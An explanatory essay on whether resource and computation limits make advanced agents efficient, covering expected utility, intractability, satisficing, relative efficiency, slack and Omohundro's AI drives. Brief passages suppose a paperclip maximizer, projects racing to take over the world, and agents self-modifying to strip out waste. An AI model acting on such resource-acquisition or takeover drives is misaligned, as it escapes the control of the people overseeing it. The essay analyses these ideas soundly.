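# Whether computational and resource limits make advanced goal-directed agents highly efficient

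## Why a goal-directed agent cannot consider everything

Anything that pursues a goal, whether a person, a company or a computer program, has limited time, energy, materials and computing power. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about what these limits do to a capable agent. Some argue that the limits push it to waste almost nothing, especially if its plans reach far into the future. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post from AI researcher Steve Omohundro's company Self-Aware Systems, explains that the agent spends resources on an efficiency improvement once and benefits for as long as it runs. Others argue that the limits make some waste permanent, because finding the best use of scarce resources itself uses those resources, and often no realistic machine could finish the task.

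### Goals, utility and expected utility

An agent is anything that chooses among actions to bring about some outcome, which is its goal. For example, a woman looking for a house might have narrowed her search to two. The plain one would suit her reasonably well whatever happens. The larger one stands on a slope, and she would love it if the foundations are sound but regret buying it if they are not.

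Utility is a number attached to each way things could turn out, higher for the outcomes the agent likes better. Say the plain house is worth 60 to her, the larger one 80 with sound foundations and 20 with bad ones, and she puts the chance of sound foundations at 70%. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, with each one weighted by its probability. For the house on the slope that comes to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62, so it narrowly beats the plain one. In general, if an action leads to outcomes $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, its expected utility is

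$$\sum_i p_i\, u(x_i).$$

If she only wants a roof for the coming winter, her goal has a short horizon. A house that her grandchildren can live in is a long-horizon goal, meaning that achieving it depends on outcomes far in the future, so she has to think about subsidence and flood maps for 2080.

Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximizing expected utility in 1738. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived the idea from conditions on an agent's preferences in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives a simple version of their result. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles and its rankings are never circular. Suppose too that no outcome is infinitely better than another, and that mixing the same third gamble into two others never changes which one the agent prefers. Then there is some utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with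 the higher expected utility.

*Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) uses the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defense system. Each interception takes two missiles at 50,000 dollars apiece, while the incoming rocket may have cost a few hundred dollars and may be heading for an empty field. The controller therefore has to compare the expected harm from the rocket with the expected cost of stopping it. If a rocket has a one in a hundred chance of doing 5 million dollars' worth of damage, the expected harm is 50,000 dollars. This is less than the 100,000 dollars needed to intercept it, so on money alone the system should let it fall. Because lives are also at stake, the designers will want to get as close to this kind of calculation as they can.

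Perfect rationality means always taking the action with the highest expected utility, without accounting for the resources needed to work out which action that is. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π. Under the theory, this person must act on everything that follows logically from what they know. That includes the digit, so they ought to compute it even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that changing the theory to account for the resources used in thinking would lead to paradox, but he could not prove it.

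### What thinking uses up

Thinking uses resources because it is a physical process. In a talk on self-improving AI, Omohundro (2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*) listed four resources that an agent uses in everything it does, whether computing or building: space, time, matter and free energy. Free energy is energy in a form that can do useful work. A charged battery has plenty of it, while the lukewarm air in a room has almost none.

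A computation needs matter, space, time and free energy. Its memory consists of matter in distinguishable states, which takes up space. Its steps happen one after another, and signals take time to cross the machine, which is a reason to build computers compactly. Flipping and erasing bits in ordinary hardware turns free energy into heat, though reversible computing could in principle avoid much of that loss. An agent can often trade one resource for another, for instance by using memory to store old results and save time, but it can't reduce its total resource use to zero.

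Physics also limits how much information an agent can store and how fast it can compute. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, cites the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a region of space can hold with a given amount of energy, and Bremermann's limit, which caps the speed of any physical computer. He also cites later work by Seth Lloyd that refines both and ties memory and speed to the free energy, matter and space available. Buildable machines fall far below these limits. As an example of what might be buildable, Omohundro cites a design by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler for a cube one millimeter across that would weigh one milligram, draw one kilowatt and perform $10^{19}$ operations per second. Nobody has built one, but it is a generous benchmark for what follows.

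### Counting the steps

Suppose an agent acts at $N$ moments. At each one it receives a sensory input, or percept, $s_t$ and then picks an action $a_t$. Its utility $U$ depends on the whole run of percepts, and its beliefs are a probability $P$ for each run of percepts given a run of actions. Call the percepts received so far $h$ and the actions already taken $b$. Let $f$ stand for one possible run of future percepts, and $r$ for the perfectly rational actions at all later moments. In this shorthand, Omohundro's formula for the perfectly rational action now is

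$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{f} U(h, f)\, P(h, f \mid b, a, r).$$

For each action open to it now, an agent following this formula goes through every way the future could unfold, assuming it will act perfectly from then on. It multiplies how good each future is by how likely it is, adds up the results, and takes the action with the largest total. This procedure implicitly includes learning from experience, search and deliberation.

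The trouble is the phrase "every way the future could unfold". With $S$ possible percepts at each moment there are $S^N$ runs of percepts, and with $A$ possible actions there are $A^N$ runs of actions. A straightforward calculation pairs each of one with each of the other and spends about $N$ steps on every pair, which gives Omohundro's count of

$$N \times S^N \times A^N.$$

Suppose an agent has only ten possible percepts and ten possible actions, and plans only ten moves ahead, so that $S$, $A$ and $N$ are all 10. The count is already $10 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{21}$ steps. Drexler's cube could complete them in 100 seconds if each step takes one operation. Planning one move further ahead raises the count to $11 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{11} = 1.1 \times 10^{23}$, which is 110 times as many steps.

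| Moves ahead ($N$) | Steps | Time on Drexler's cube |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10^{21}$ | 100 seconds |
| 11 | $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3 hours |
| 12 | $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ | 14 days |
| 13 | $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ | 4 years |
| 15 | $1.5 \times 10^{31}$ | 48,000 years |

More hardware barely helps. A million cubes working in parallel would weigh a kilogram and draw a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large power station, but would give the agent only a little under three extra moves. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the computation it needs grows too fast with the size of the problem for any realistic machine. They usually count polynomial growth as tractable and anything faster as intractable. A machine a thousand times faster can take on a much bigger problem if the work grows like $N^2$ or $N^3$, but it adds only a move or two when $N$ is in the exponent, as it is here.

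The count by itself doesn't show that perfect rationality is out of reach in any particular case. It measures one crude method, and many problems have structure that a better method can exploit. For instance, if the future depends only on the present situation, the agent can work backwards from the last move without listing whole histories.

Proofs of hardness go further, because they cover every possible method. In *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, Liu (2026) studies an agent that has a fixed, finite list of actions and receives one signal about the state of the world. The agent knows exactly how the signal was produced, as an investor might know how a firm's accounts are compiled and audited, and has to work out what it implies. Liu proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can always pick the best action, unless one action is best in every state, so the signal doesn't matter.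 This holds even if only two signals are possible. It also holds if the agent needs only a nearly best action, as long as the guarantee must hold after every signal.

Like most results of this kind, Liu's rests on a standard unproved conjecture about computation, in this case that certain counting problems have no fast solution. If the conjecture holds, no general-purpose procedure is always both right and quick across all possible signals and ways of producing them. The result still leaves room for agents that do very well most of the time. When the number of possible signals is modest, an agent can do nearly as well as possible on average by drawing random samples.

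People who expect advanced agents to be highly efficient already know about these limits. Omohundro, who is one of them, concludes from the count that real systems must approximate rational action. He then asks what the best approximation would be on a given amount of hardware, a question close to what theorists call bounded optimality. Both sides accept that perfect rationality is infeasible in most environments, but they disagree about how much waste remains in the approximation.

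### Good enough

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon took up the same difficulty in the 1950s, with people and firms in mind. So did the statistician I. J. Good, who observed that following the rules of rational behavior itself takes time and effort. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both at first kept expected utility as the standard of a good choice but objected to how much effort it takes to meet. Simon's favorite illustration was chess, where finding the best move by the textbook method would require evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, and there is little reason to expect everyday decisions to be easier.

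Simon called the alternative bounded rationality, meaning decision-making by agents with limited information, time and computation. In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he proposed replacing the "global rationality" of economic theory with something that real organisms could carry out. The best-known proposal from this work is satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard, called the aspiration level, and then stopping. Our house buyer might decide to accept any house she would score at 70 or more, view houses one at a time, and take the first that qualifies. She never has to rank the whole market or work out what she would have found next month.

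Simon describes a seller who will accept any price of at least 15,000 dollars. One objection is that the seller would prefer 25,000 dollars to 16,000, even though both are acceptable. One of Simon's replies is that the seller may never have both offers at the same time. Offers tend to come one by one, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Accepting a good enough option in this way can save a great deal of work. Simon tried it on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations. Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 because he looked for a line that led to a clearly won position rather than the best line. Two positions are a small sample, and the method depends on clearly won positions being reasonably common and easy to recognize. Still, the example shows that much of the computation required for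 perfect rationality can come from searching for the best option.

Whether a satisficing agent is efficient depends on how much effort each step of the search takes, as well as on its aspiration level. Suppose the scores of the houses on the market are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the time and effort of each viewing takes half a point off the buyer's result. If she accepts the first house that scores at least 70, she views 3.3 houses on average and ends up with one worth 85, or about 83 after the deductions. A level of 90 would mean ten viewings on average but leave her with 90. If she lives abroad and each viewing takes off 12.5 points, a level of 70 leaves her with about 43, while a level of 50 would leave her with 50. At 4.5 points a viewing, 70 is the best level. An onlooker would see a buyer with a level of 70 follow the same rule and behave the same way in all three cases.

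Simon knew this, and worked out in an appendix how a seller could set the level correctly. The right acceptance price on any given day equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the right price on every later day. With a fixed final day, the seller can calculate this backwards from the end. But the calculation requires virtually complete information about the offers likely on all the remaining days, far more than the seller needs to apply a price already set. Setting the the right price therefore brings back the demands that satisficing was supposed to avoid.

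Simon suggests that a seller without that information will start with a high price, see what offers come in, and adjust. Aspiration levels tend to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. Over many similar choices, this feedback can lead an agent to a sensible level. Someone who sells houses for a living may well get close to the right one, but most people sell only a few houses in their lives and so get little of this feedback. Simon notes that we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence if search cost and payoff were in the same units, but the agent doesn't generally know its search cost. An observer would need to know the spread of scores and the cost of a viewing to judge whether our buyer's 70 was wasteful, and she knew neither when she picked the number.

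## What it means for an agent to be efficient or to have slack

When the house buyer's friends call her search efficient, they could mean several things. They could mean that none of them could have told her a better way to choose. This is relative efficiency, which means making no error that a given observer could systematically predict or improve on. They could mean that she got a good house for very few weekends of looking. This is resource efficiency, which means getting as much of the goal as possible from each unit of a stated resource. Or they could mean that no other method would have served a brain like hers better in that market, which comes close to bounded optimality. An argument that establishes one of these about an advanced AI may not establish the others.

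### Errors an observer could predict

The relative notion comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote much of the AI material on the website Arbital. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy always does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best one the observer can think of.

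Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. An astronomer who predicts that the estimate will be 10% too high must have some reason for thinking so, and the AI could follow the same reasoning and lower its estimate. The estimate may still be far off, as long as the astronomer can't predict whether it will be too high or too low.

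This makes relative efficiency different from accuracy. Suppose one AI's estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 20%, while another's are always exactly 5% too high. The second AI is closer to the truth about four times in five, and its average squared error is 5² = 25, compared with 20² = 400 for the first. But only the second fails the test of relative efficiency, because an observer who has noticed the pattern can correct for it and do better every time.

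The usual example for actions is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose trading with humans seems likely to bring it a million paperclips, but an observer can think of a way to get two million. The AI probably won't settle for trade, unless trade is worth more than it seems or the observer's plan has a hidden flaw. It won't necessarily follow the observer's plan either, since it may have a better one.

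Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing such an AI as a mindless device that checks how many paperclips the future would contain after each possible output, then produces the output with the highest count. The metaphor is meant to stop people imagining that they could talk the AI into something, but it overstates what the AI could do. The device could print a 4096-bit encryption key at once, while a real agent would have to work the key out, which may well be infeasible. Failing to do so doesn't make the agent inefficient relative to humans, because humans can't do it either. An agent can therefore be efficient relative to humans and still face hard limits on computation.

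### Markets, chess engines and corporations

The price of a heavily traded share is the closest everyday equivalent to epistemic efficiency. The efficient markets hypothesis holds that such prices already reflect what traders know. Arbital applies this over short periods, arguing that anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% moves in the shares of large American companies a month ahead is mistaken. Prices can still be wrong, and they sometimes fall sharply when traders find out. Even a long run of profits is weak evidence that someone can predict these falls, because a trader who sells what amounts to insurance against big price moves can collect small fees for years and then lose everything in one crash.

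Markets become efficient because an error in a price is a chance to make money. A trader who notices that a share is too cheap buys it, and the buying pushes the price up. But traders have no reason to keep looking for mispriced shares once the search costs more than the likely profit. A single agent has no rivals who profit by correcting its errors, so markets illustrate efficiency but give little reason to expect it in an AI. Yudkowsky instead argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would be efficient because it could use any line of thought that a human could.

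Markets don't choose strategies either. Arbital points out that nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars to get a market to design a nuclear plant that no individual could improve on.

A chess engine from 1985 could lose to a fairly strong amateur and might have visible quirks, such as moving its queen more often than necessary. By 2015 an ordinary player could no longer find such quirks in an engine without a computer's help. If the engine made a move that looked like a blunder, the player's best guess was that they had missed the reason it was good, so the engine was instrumentally efficient relative to that player.

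The same engine may not be efficient relative to a grandmaster with several hours to think. Arbital allows that a human could sometimes have found a better move than the engines of that period. Engines have improved a great deal since. But in a position called a fortress, one side is well behind in material yet can't be beaten, and engines have often scored these positions as wins for the stronger side. A grandmaster who recognizes the fortress can predict the direction of the error, so the engine's estimate is inefficient relative to the grandmaster, even if the grandmaster would lose every game against the engine.

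The engine is the same in both cases, but the observer's knowledge and time to think differ. This matters for one reader's argument on the Arbital page that a superintelligence would be efficient at everything. According to this argument, the AI would correct any bias it knew about and would be better than humans at predicting its own errors, so it would already have corrected any bias that a human could predict.

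The argument leaves out the computation that thinking requires. Lowering an estimate by 10% takes almost none, so the argument works well for the star. But suppose the AI plans routes for 10,000 delivery vans, and a human critic picks one van and studies its route for an afternoon. To be sure the critic can't find an improvement, the AI has to plan every route at least as well as the critic could plan that one. A fast enough AI could do this, but one with limited computing power might sensibly leave some routes imperfect, and the critic would then have a fair chance of finding one.

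Corporations fall further short. The video *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* presents the argument that they are already a kind of superintelligence, since they outperform individual humans at a range of mental tasks and pursue profit rather than humanity's goals. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts this only for work that many people can do in parallel, such as designing an airliner, which Boeing can do far better than any one of its engineers could. Strategy is harder to divide up. If a company the size of Microsoft had taken up Go in 2010, it could have put its strongest player in charge, but it would probably still have lost to the world champion. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against the rest of the world, in which the public voted on each move.

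Companies also make mistakes that outsiders can see. A share price often jumps when a company fires its chief executive or drops a policy that many investors had known for years to be bad. The mistake persisted because those investors couldn't make money by correcting it themselves. The share price can therefore be efficient while the company isn't, because the price already reflects the bad policy and outsiders can't reliably predict when the company will drop it.

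Companies are inefficient partly because the people in them have their own goals. An executive may pass up a profitable plan out of fear of personal legal liability. Very few companies run internal prediction markets, where employees bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. Arbital suggests that the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers.

### How much depends on full efficiency

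In the comments on the Arbital page, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objects that very few arguments about superintelligence need efficiency in this strong sense. He writes that being efficient relative to humans roughly means being smarter than them in every way, while people usually discuss systems that are smarter in some ways. He argues that when the last human advantage disappears, it becomes harder for humans to do anything useful, but neither the economic value of an AI nor the problem of making it safe changes in kind. On this view, full efficiency is enough to produce many of the effects people care about, but almost none of them require it.

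Yudkowsky replies that efficiency is very plausible given enough raw cognitive power, and that the concept is useful in argument. It can be used to quickly answer anyone who predicts that a powerful AI will pursue its goal by a method that a human can see is poor, and to distinguish superintelligences from corporations. He concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs, but adds that an AI has to be efficient in some domain to matter, since otherwise it couldn't even play superhuman chess. That last point is fair, but an AI could beat everyone at chess and still run a warehouse in ways that its staff could improve, so the point only supports efficiency in particular domains, which Christiano didn't need to deny.

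In a separate exchange on Arbital, Yudkowsky asked Christiano (2015) about an AI that was 95% as cognitively efficient as others with the same resources. Christiano imagined two projects racing to take over the world, with the more productive one winning. Luck typically moves each project's productivity up or down by a factor of two. He estimated that a project with a 5% handicap would still have about a 48% chance of winning.

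The 5% handicap hardly matters because luck affects productivity so much more. On a logarithmic scale, the handicap is $\ln 0.95 \approx -0.05$, while the difference in luck between the two projects has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times \ln 2 \approx 0.98$, about 19 times as much. On the same assumptions, a project half as productive as its rival would have a 24% chance of winning. Christiano notes that a small handicap matters more when luck varies less, when there are more competitors, or when the race is long enough for luck to average out. For example, if luck typically changed productivity by only 10%, the 5% handicap would cut the chance of winning to 35%. Christiano also warns that people can easily judge one approach to AI to be 10% as effective as another when it is actually 0.0001% as effective.

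### Which resource?

An agent can be efficient relative to an observer and still waste a great deal of energy or material, because the standard is set by what the observer knows, which may fall far short of what physics allows. Around 1800, the best steam engines turned only a few percent of the energy in coal into useful work. If an agent had been building those engines, no engineer alive could have suggested a much better design, so the agent would have been efficient relative to all of them. Modern power stations can convert 40% or more.

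A frugal agent, on the other hand, can choose badly. A chess program that always plays the first legal move on its list uses hardly any electricity and loses. A high return per unit of a resource can even be a sign of choosing badly. In the housing market described earlier, a buyer who takes the first house she sees gets an average of 50 points from one viewing. If she holds out for at least 90, she averages 95 points from ten viewings, or 9.5 per viewing. Taking the first house is therefore about five times as efficient per viewing, but after subtracting half a point for each viewing, it leaves her with 49.5 points instead of 90. Comparing returns per unit makes sense mainly between agents that reach the same result or have the same amount to spend.

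A claim about resource efficiency also has to be specific about which resource is meant, because using less of one often means using more of another. Suppose a program estimates a house's flood risk by simulating thousands of years of weather. A run normally takes an hour, but someone buying the house wants the answer in half that time. She has at least three ways to get it.

| Method | Time | Energy | Chips | Typical error |
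|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 60 minutes | 100 watt-hours | 1 | 1.0 percentage point |
| Run the chip twice as fast | 30 minutes | 400 watt-hours | 1 | 1.0 percentage point |
| Split the work between two chips | 30 minutes | 100 watt-hours | 2 | 1.0 percentage point |
| Simulate half as many years | 30 minutes | 50 watt-hours | 1 | 1.4 percentage points |

The figures come from two rules. In a basic model of a chip, the energy per operation grows with the square of the voltage, and the voltage has to rise in step with the speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy per operation. The typical error of a random sample shrinks with the square root of the sample's size, so halving the sample makes the error about 1.4 times as large. A buyer with a spare chip would split the work between chips, while one running on a small battery might accept the less accurate answer.

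Memory can also save time. Chess programs can use stored tables to look up the correct result of any position with seven or fewer pieces instead of doing a long search, but the tables take up well over ten terabytes.

A dispute about the human brain in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a post on the forum LessWrong, involves the same kind of trade-off. One side argues that brains are very slow but get an enormous amount out of each circuit cycle, so even a superintelligence would think little faster than an artificial brain running on equivalent hardware at the same clock rate. A critic accepts the analysis but asks why the AI should be limited to equivalent hardware, since its builders could supply far more material and energy and tolerate the inefficiency. Both could be right, because one is talking about output per cycle and the other about total output.

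### Slack: waste, reserve and surplus

In everyday use, someone has slack when no constraint binds them. A constraint binds if loosening it would let them do better. In project planning, a task has three days of slack if it could finish three days late without delaying anything else. A buyer with $500,000 has slack in her budget if the house she likes best costs $400,000.

The everyday definition of slack leaves out resources that an agent uses badly. By that definition, a delivery robot that runs until its battery is flat has no slack in its battery, because the battery is a binding constraint. But if one of the robot's brakes drags, some of the charge goes into heating the brake. A broader definition includes this lost charge by counting as slack any resource or performance that the agent doesn't put toward its goal. Slack in this sense can be waste, reserve or surplus, which are working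 labels rather than standard terms.

Waste is slack that the agent could remove with a net gain to its own goal, after counting the time and resources the removal takes. Suppose the robot makes 48 deliveries a day with the dragging brake and would make 50 without it. The repair takes a day, so the robot loses 48 deliveries and needs 24 working days at the faster rate to make them up. If the robot has years of work ahead, leaving the brake unrepaired is waste. If the owner plans to scrap it in ten days, the repair would reduce total deliveries, so the charge lost to the brake isn't waste. Measuring only the heat from the brake wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

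Reserve is capacity that an agent leaves idle on purpose because it protects or advances the goal. After the repair, the owner might set the robot to stop after 40 deliveries, keeping a fifth of its charge in case a blocked street forces a detour. The robot then makes ten fewer deliveries a day. Suppose that getting stranded would lose 80 deliveries, and that without the reserve it would happen one day in five. The reserve then saves 16 deliveries a day on average, more than the ten given up, so it is worth keeping. If the robot would get stranded only one day in twenty, the reserve would save just four deliveries a day, and at least some of it would be waste, even though the owner set it aside deliberately.

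Surplus is a resource so plentiful that using less of it would gain the agent nothing. If customers place only 30 orders a day, the robot finishes with plenty of charge left, even after allowing for detours, and some of that charge is surplus. If the owner cares only about deliveries and not the electricity bill, the dragging brake no longer matters, and a day spent repairing it would lose 30 deliveries for no gain. An agent can therefore have good reason to ignore an obvious fault when the resource the fault uses up isn't scarce.

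Random errors also reduce deliveries, but they are harder to remove. On some days the robot picks a street blocked by a broken-down truck, and nobody could have known that morning which street would be better. If the robot reaches the same railroad crossing every afternoon just as the barrier comes down, the loss is systematic. An observer who notices the pattern can suggest leaving five minutes earlier, and the delay is waste if changing the schedule takes less effort than the saved time is worth.

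## The argument that goals push agents toward efficient use of resources

The robot's owner repairs the dragging brake because the extra deliveries will soon make up for the lost day. Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would look for faults like this in itself and repair them, whatever its goal happened to be. Later writers usually cite the version in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008). The argument has five steps:

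1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more usable space, time, matter and free energy.
2. An agent that uses up these resources without getting anything it wants therefore achieves less of its goal than it could.
3. An agent that understands its own design and can change it is able to find such losses and remove them.
4. A rational agent takes whichever action most increases its expected utility.
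5. So a rational, self-improving agent will remove its losses.

Omohundro calls this tendency a drive, meaning that the agent will follow it unless its goals give it a reason not to. For example, a program whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible would improve its search algorithms and compress its data. It might keep the data compressed in main memory and unpack it only in the small, fast cache near the processor, even if no human programmer would bother with something so complicated. It would keep detailed memories of games that could help it win later and forget the rest.

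More resources help most when the goal is open-ended. A game-playing program that only has to beat one beginner has more computing power than it needs on any laptop, so a faster search would gain it nothing. It also doesn't follow that an agent will remove an inefficiency just because doing so would help. A rational agent takes the best action available, and that may be something else even when removing the inefficiency would be worth the effort.

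The agent also has to be able and willing to change itself. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that self-improvement is less likely than most people assume, because an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems. This argument probably applies more strongly to a complete redesign than to a faster search algorithm. A flawed agent may also damage itself while trying to repair its flaws.

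### Why an AI might do better than evolution

Natural selection corrects only failures that occur and cost animals offspring. A male bird once saw its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car, took it for a rival and flew at it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If birds had evolved among shiny bumpers, the males that ignored them would have left more offspring, and the habit would have died out. Omohundro thinks this limit on natural selection explains why people behave sensibly in situations their ancestors often met and make systematic mistakes in new ones.

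A self-improving AI could look for failures before they happen. The delivery robot could simulate a street it has never visited and discover that its route planner would send it around the same block forever. This is an advantage over evolution, but Omohundro also expects such systems to consider every situation they might face. There are far too many for any agent to check, as the step count for perfect rationality showed. A self-improving AI would have to choose among them, and it would make sense to start with those that are likely or would do serious harm.

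Omohundro later looked at systems that approximate rational action as well as their computing power allows. As computing power increases, the best design progresses from fixed responses to simple learning, then to memory of particular events, deliberation, reasoning about its own reasoning, and self-improvement. Omohundro found that sufficiently powerful systems of this kind still have the drives. But the best design for a very weak machine doesn't include self-improvement, so the machine will never check itself for waste, even though it performs as well as its hardware permits.

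### Dividing resources among competing uses

An agent can waste resources by dividing them badly among its parts, even if each part works well. Omohundro's example is a body with limited room for a heart and lungs. If a little more space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the body would work better with a bigger heart and smaller lungs. At the best division, a little extra space would do equal good in either organ. Omohundro calls this the resource balance principle and applies it to computer memory, program code and the length of words.

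Applying the principle can reveal very large losses. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hypothetical hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three, and training nurses to insert central lines hygienically costs $10,000 and saves 100. If the administrator pays for the transplant and then can't afford the training, 99 more people die than if the administrator had chosen the training instead.

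Most agents will have corrected errors this large already. To see what happens after that, suppose an agent divides 100 hours of computing time between planning and checking its plans. If it spends $x$ hours on planning, its utility is

$$U(x) = 2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{100 - x}.$$

An extra hour of planning adds about $1/\sqrt{x}$, and an extra hour of checking adds about $1/(2\sqrt{100-x})$. The two are equal at $x = 80$, so the best split is 80 hours of planning and 20 hours of checking.

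| Hours on planning | Utility | Shortfall from the best split | Gain from moving one more hour to planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.21 | 5.1% | 0.070 |
| 60 | 21.82 | 2.4% | 0.049 |
| 70 | 22.21 | 0.7% | 0.027 |
| 79 | 22.359 | 0.008% | 0.002 |
| 80 | 22.361 | none | none |

An equal split loses about 5% compared with the best split, while a 70/30 split loses about 0.7%. The first hour moved away from the equal split gains about 40 times as much as the last hour needed to reach the best one. If moving each hour reduces the agent's utility by 0.03, and the agent will use the split only once, it should stop at 69/31. The remaining 0.8% shortfall isn't waste, because removing it would use up more utility than it would add.

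An agent that uses the same split every day should move the last hour too. It still loses 0.03 by doing so, but it gains 0.0017 a day and breaks even after 18 days. The strongest part of Omohundro's case is that the longer an agent expects to benefit from an improvement, the smaller the improvements worth making.

However, the agent also has to find the best split. Suppose it doesn't know the formula and has to compare splits by trying them, and its daily results vary by about 1% for unrelated reasons. One day of each is enough to show fairly reliably that 80 hours is better than 50. Showing that 80 is better than 70 takes about 18 days of each, and showing that 80 is better than 79 would take about 370 years of each.

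The pressure to improve therefore weakens as an agent approaches the best split, and the remaining errors get harder to detect. Omohundro's argument supports efficiency only up to the point where finding and making the next improvement would use more resources than it would gain. How close that point is to the optimum depends on the problem. In this example an agent can miss the best split by ten hours and lose little, because each extra hour spent on either job is worth slightly less than the one before. A shortfall matters more in some other projects, since an agent with only 90% of the steel a bridge needs can't complete the bridge.

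### Agents that their makers have already optimized

Yudkowsky has a separate argument that doesn't depend on the agent improving itself. Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized* gives two reasons to expect that strong and general optimization will have shaped any AI powerful enough to affect whether humanity survives. In practice, developers are unlikely to produce such an AI without a great deal of optimization, and if they did, the AI would then optimize itself.

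Either reason would be enough, so the thesis fails only if both do. Yudkowsky allows one exception, an AI that developers make by applying huge amounts of computing power to known algorithms and then somehow prevent from modifying itself or building other agents. He thinks preventing this would be harder than making the AI. He put the probability of the thesis at 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that both reasons fail. If the reasons were independent and equally likely to fail, each would have only a 50% chance of holding, so being 75% confident in the thesis doesn't require much confidence in either reason.

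The meaning of "strong and general" optimization is less clear. One reader on the Arbital page wonders whether it means selection over many generations, improvement in many respects at once, or pressure to become good at optimizing. The exception is also puzzling, because known algorithms can already be extremely efficient. Dijkstra's algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, for instance, has been a standard method for decades.

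Efficiency also depends on what developers optimize for. A company that sells answers may work hard on their accuracy and ignore how much electricity its AI uses, particularly if electricity is cheap. The AI could then give answers that no human can improve on while using twice the power it needs. Heavy optimization by developers is therefore better evidence of relative efficiency in the tasks they care about than of resource efficiency in general.

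### Circular preferences and sure losses

Omohundro also argues that removing waste would turn an agent into an expected-utility maximizer. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. In Arbital's version of this example, the person starts with a slice of mushroom pizza, pays a penny to exchange it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. They end up with the slice they started with and one penny less, so they would have been better off keeping it.

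Inconsistent beliefs can have a similar effect. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain. The agent will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and the same for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells the agent both tickets at that price collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not it rains.

Omohundro calls weaknesses like these vulnerabilities, because they use up an agent's resources for no benefit. A self-improving agent will therefore try to remove them. Omohundro cites theorems by von Neumann, Savage and others to conclude that an agent with no vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximizing expected utility. So whatever design a self-improving agent starts from, it should end up close to the rational agent of economic theory.

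In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) examines a version of this argument and concludes that it fails. He begins with the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result places on preferences, one of which rules out outcomes that are infinitely better or worse than others. Nobody has shown that an agent that breaks this condition faces a sure loss. For example, an AI that regarded some catastrophe as infinitely bad would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. Each payment buys the AI something it wants, so neither is a sure loss, though the second may look foolish. An agent can therefore avoid every sure loss without maximizing expected utility.

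Bales then asks whether an advanced AI would avoid sure losses, since even successful companies don't always do so. Suppose a board of three is choosing between sites X, Y and Z for a factory. From best to worst, Alice ranks them Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so in principle someone could charge it for a series of switches that ends at the site it started with. Boards still decide by majority vote, presumably because this rarely happens or because voting has other advantages.

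An AI might have equally good reasons to leave some of its preferences inconsistent. An inconsistency does no harm if nobody exploits it and no ordinary event triggers it. To exploit it, someone has to know about it and be able to offer the right trades. Anyone who wants to take advantage of the AI could also lie to it or threaten it, and consistent preferences don't protect against that.

Making preferences consistent also has drawbacks. Developers could put the same effort into teaching the AI about the stock market, which might protect it from larger losses. Checking every combination of preferences is intractable if the AI describes the world in enough detail. And an AI with circular preferences might not want a consistent successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Any consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it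 might pay to exchange C for A, which the original AI would regard as paying for something worse.

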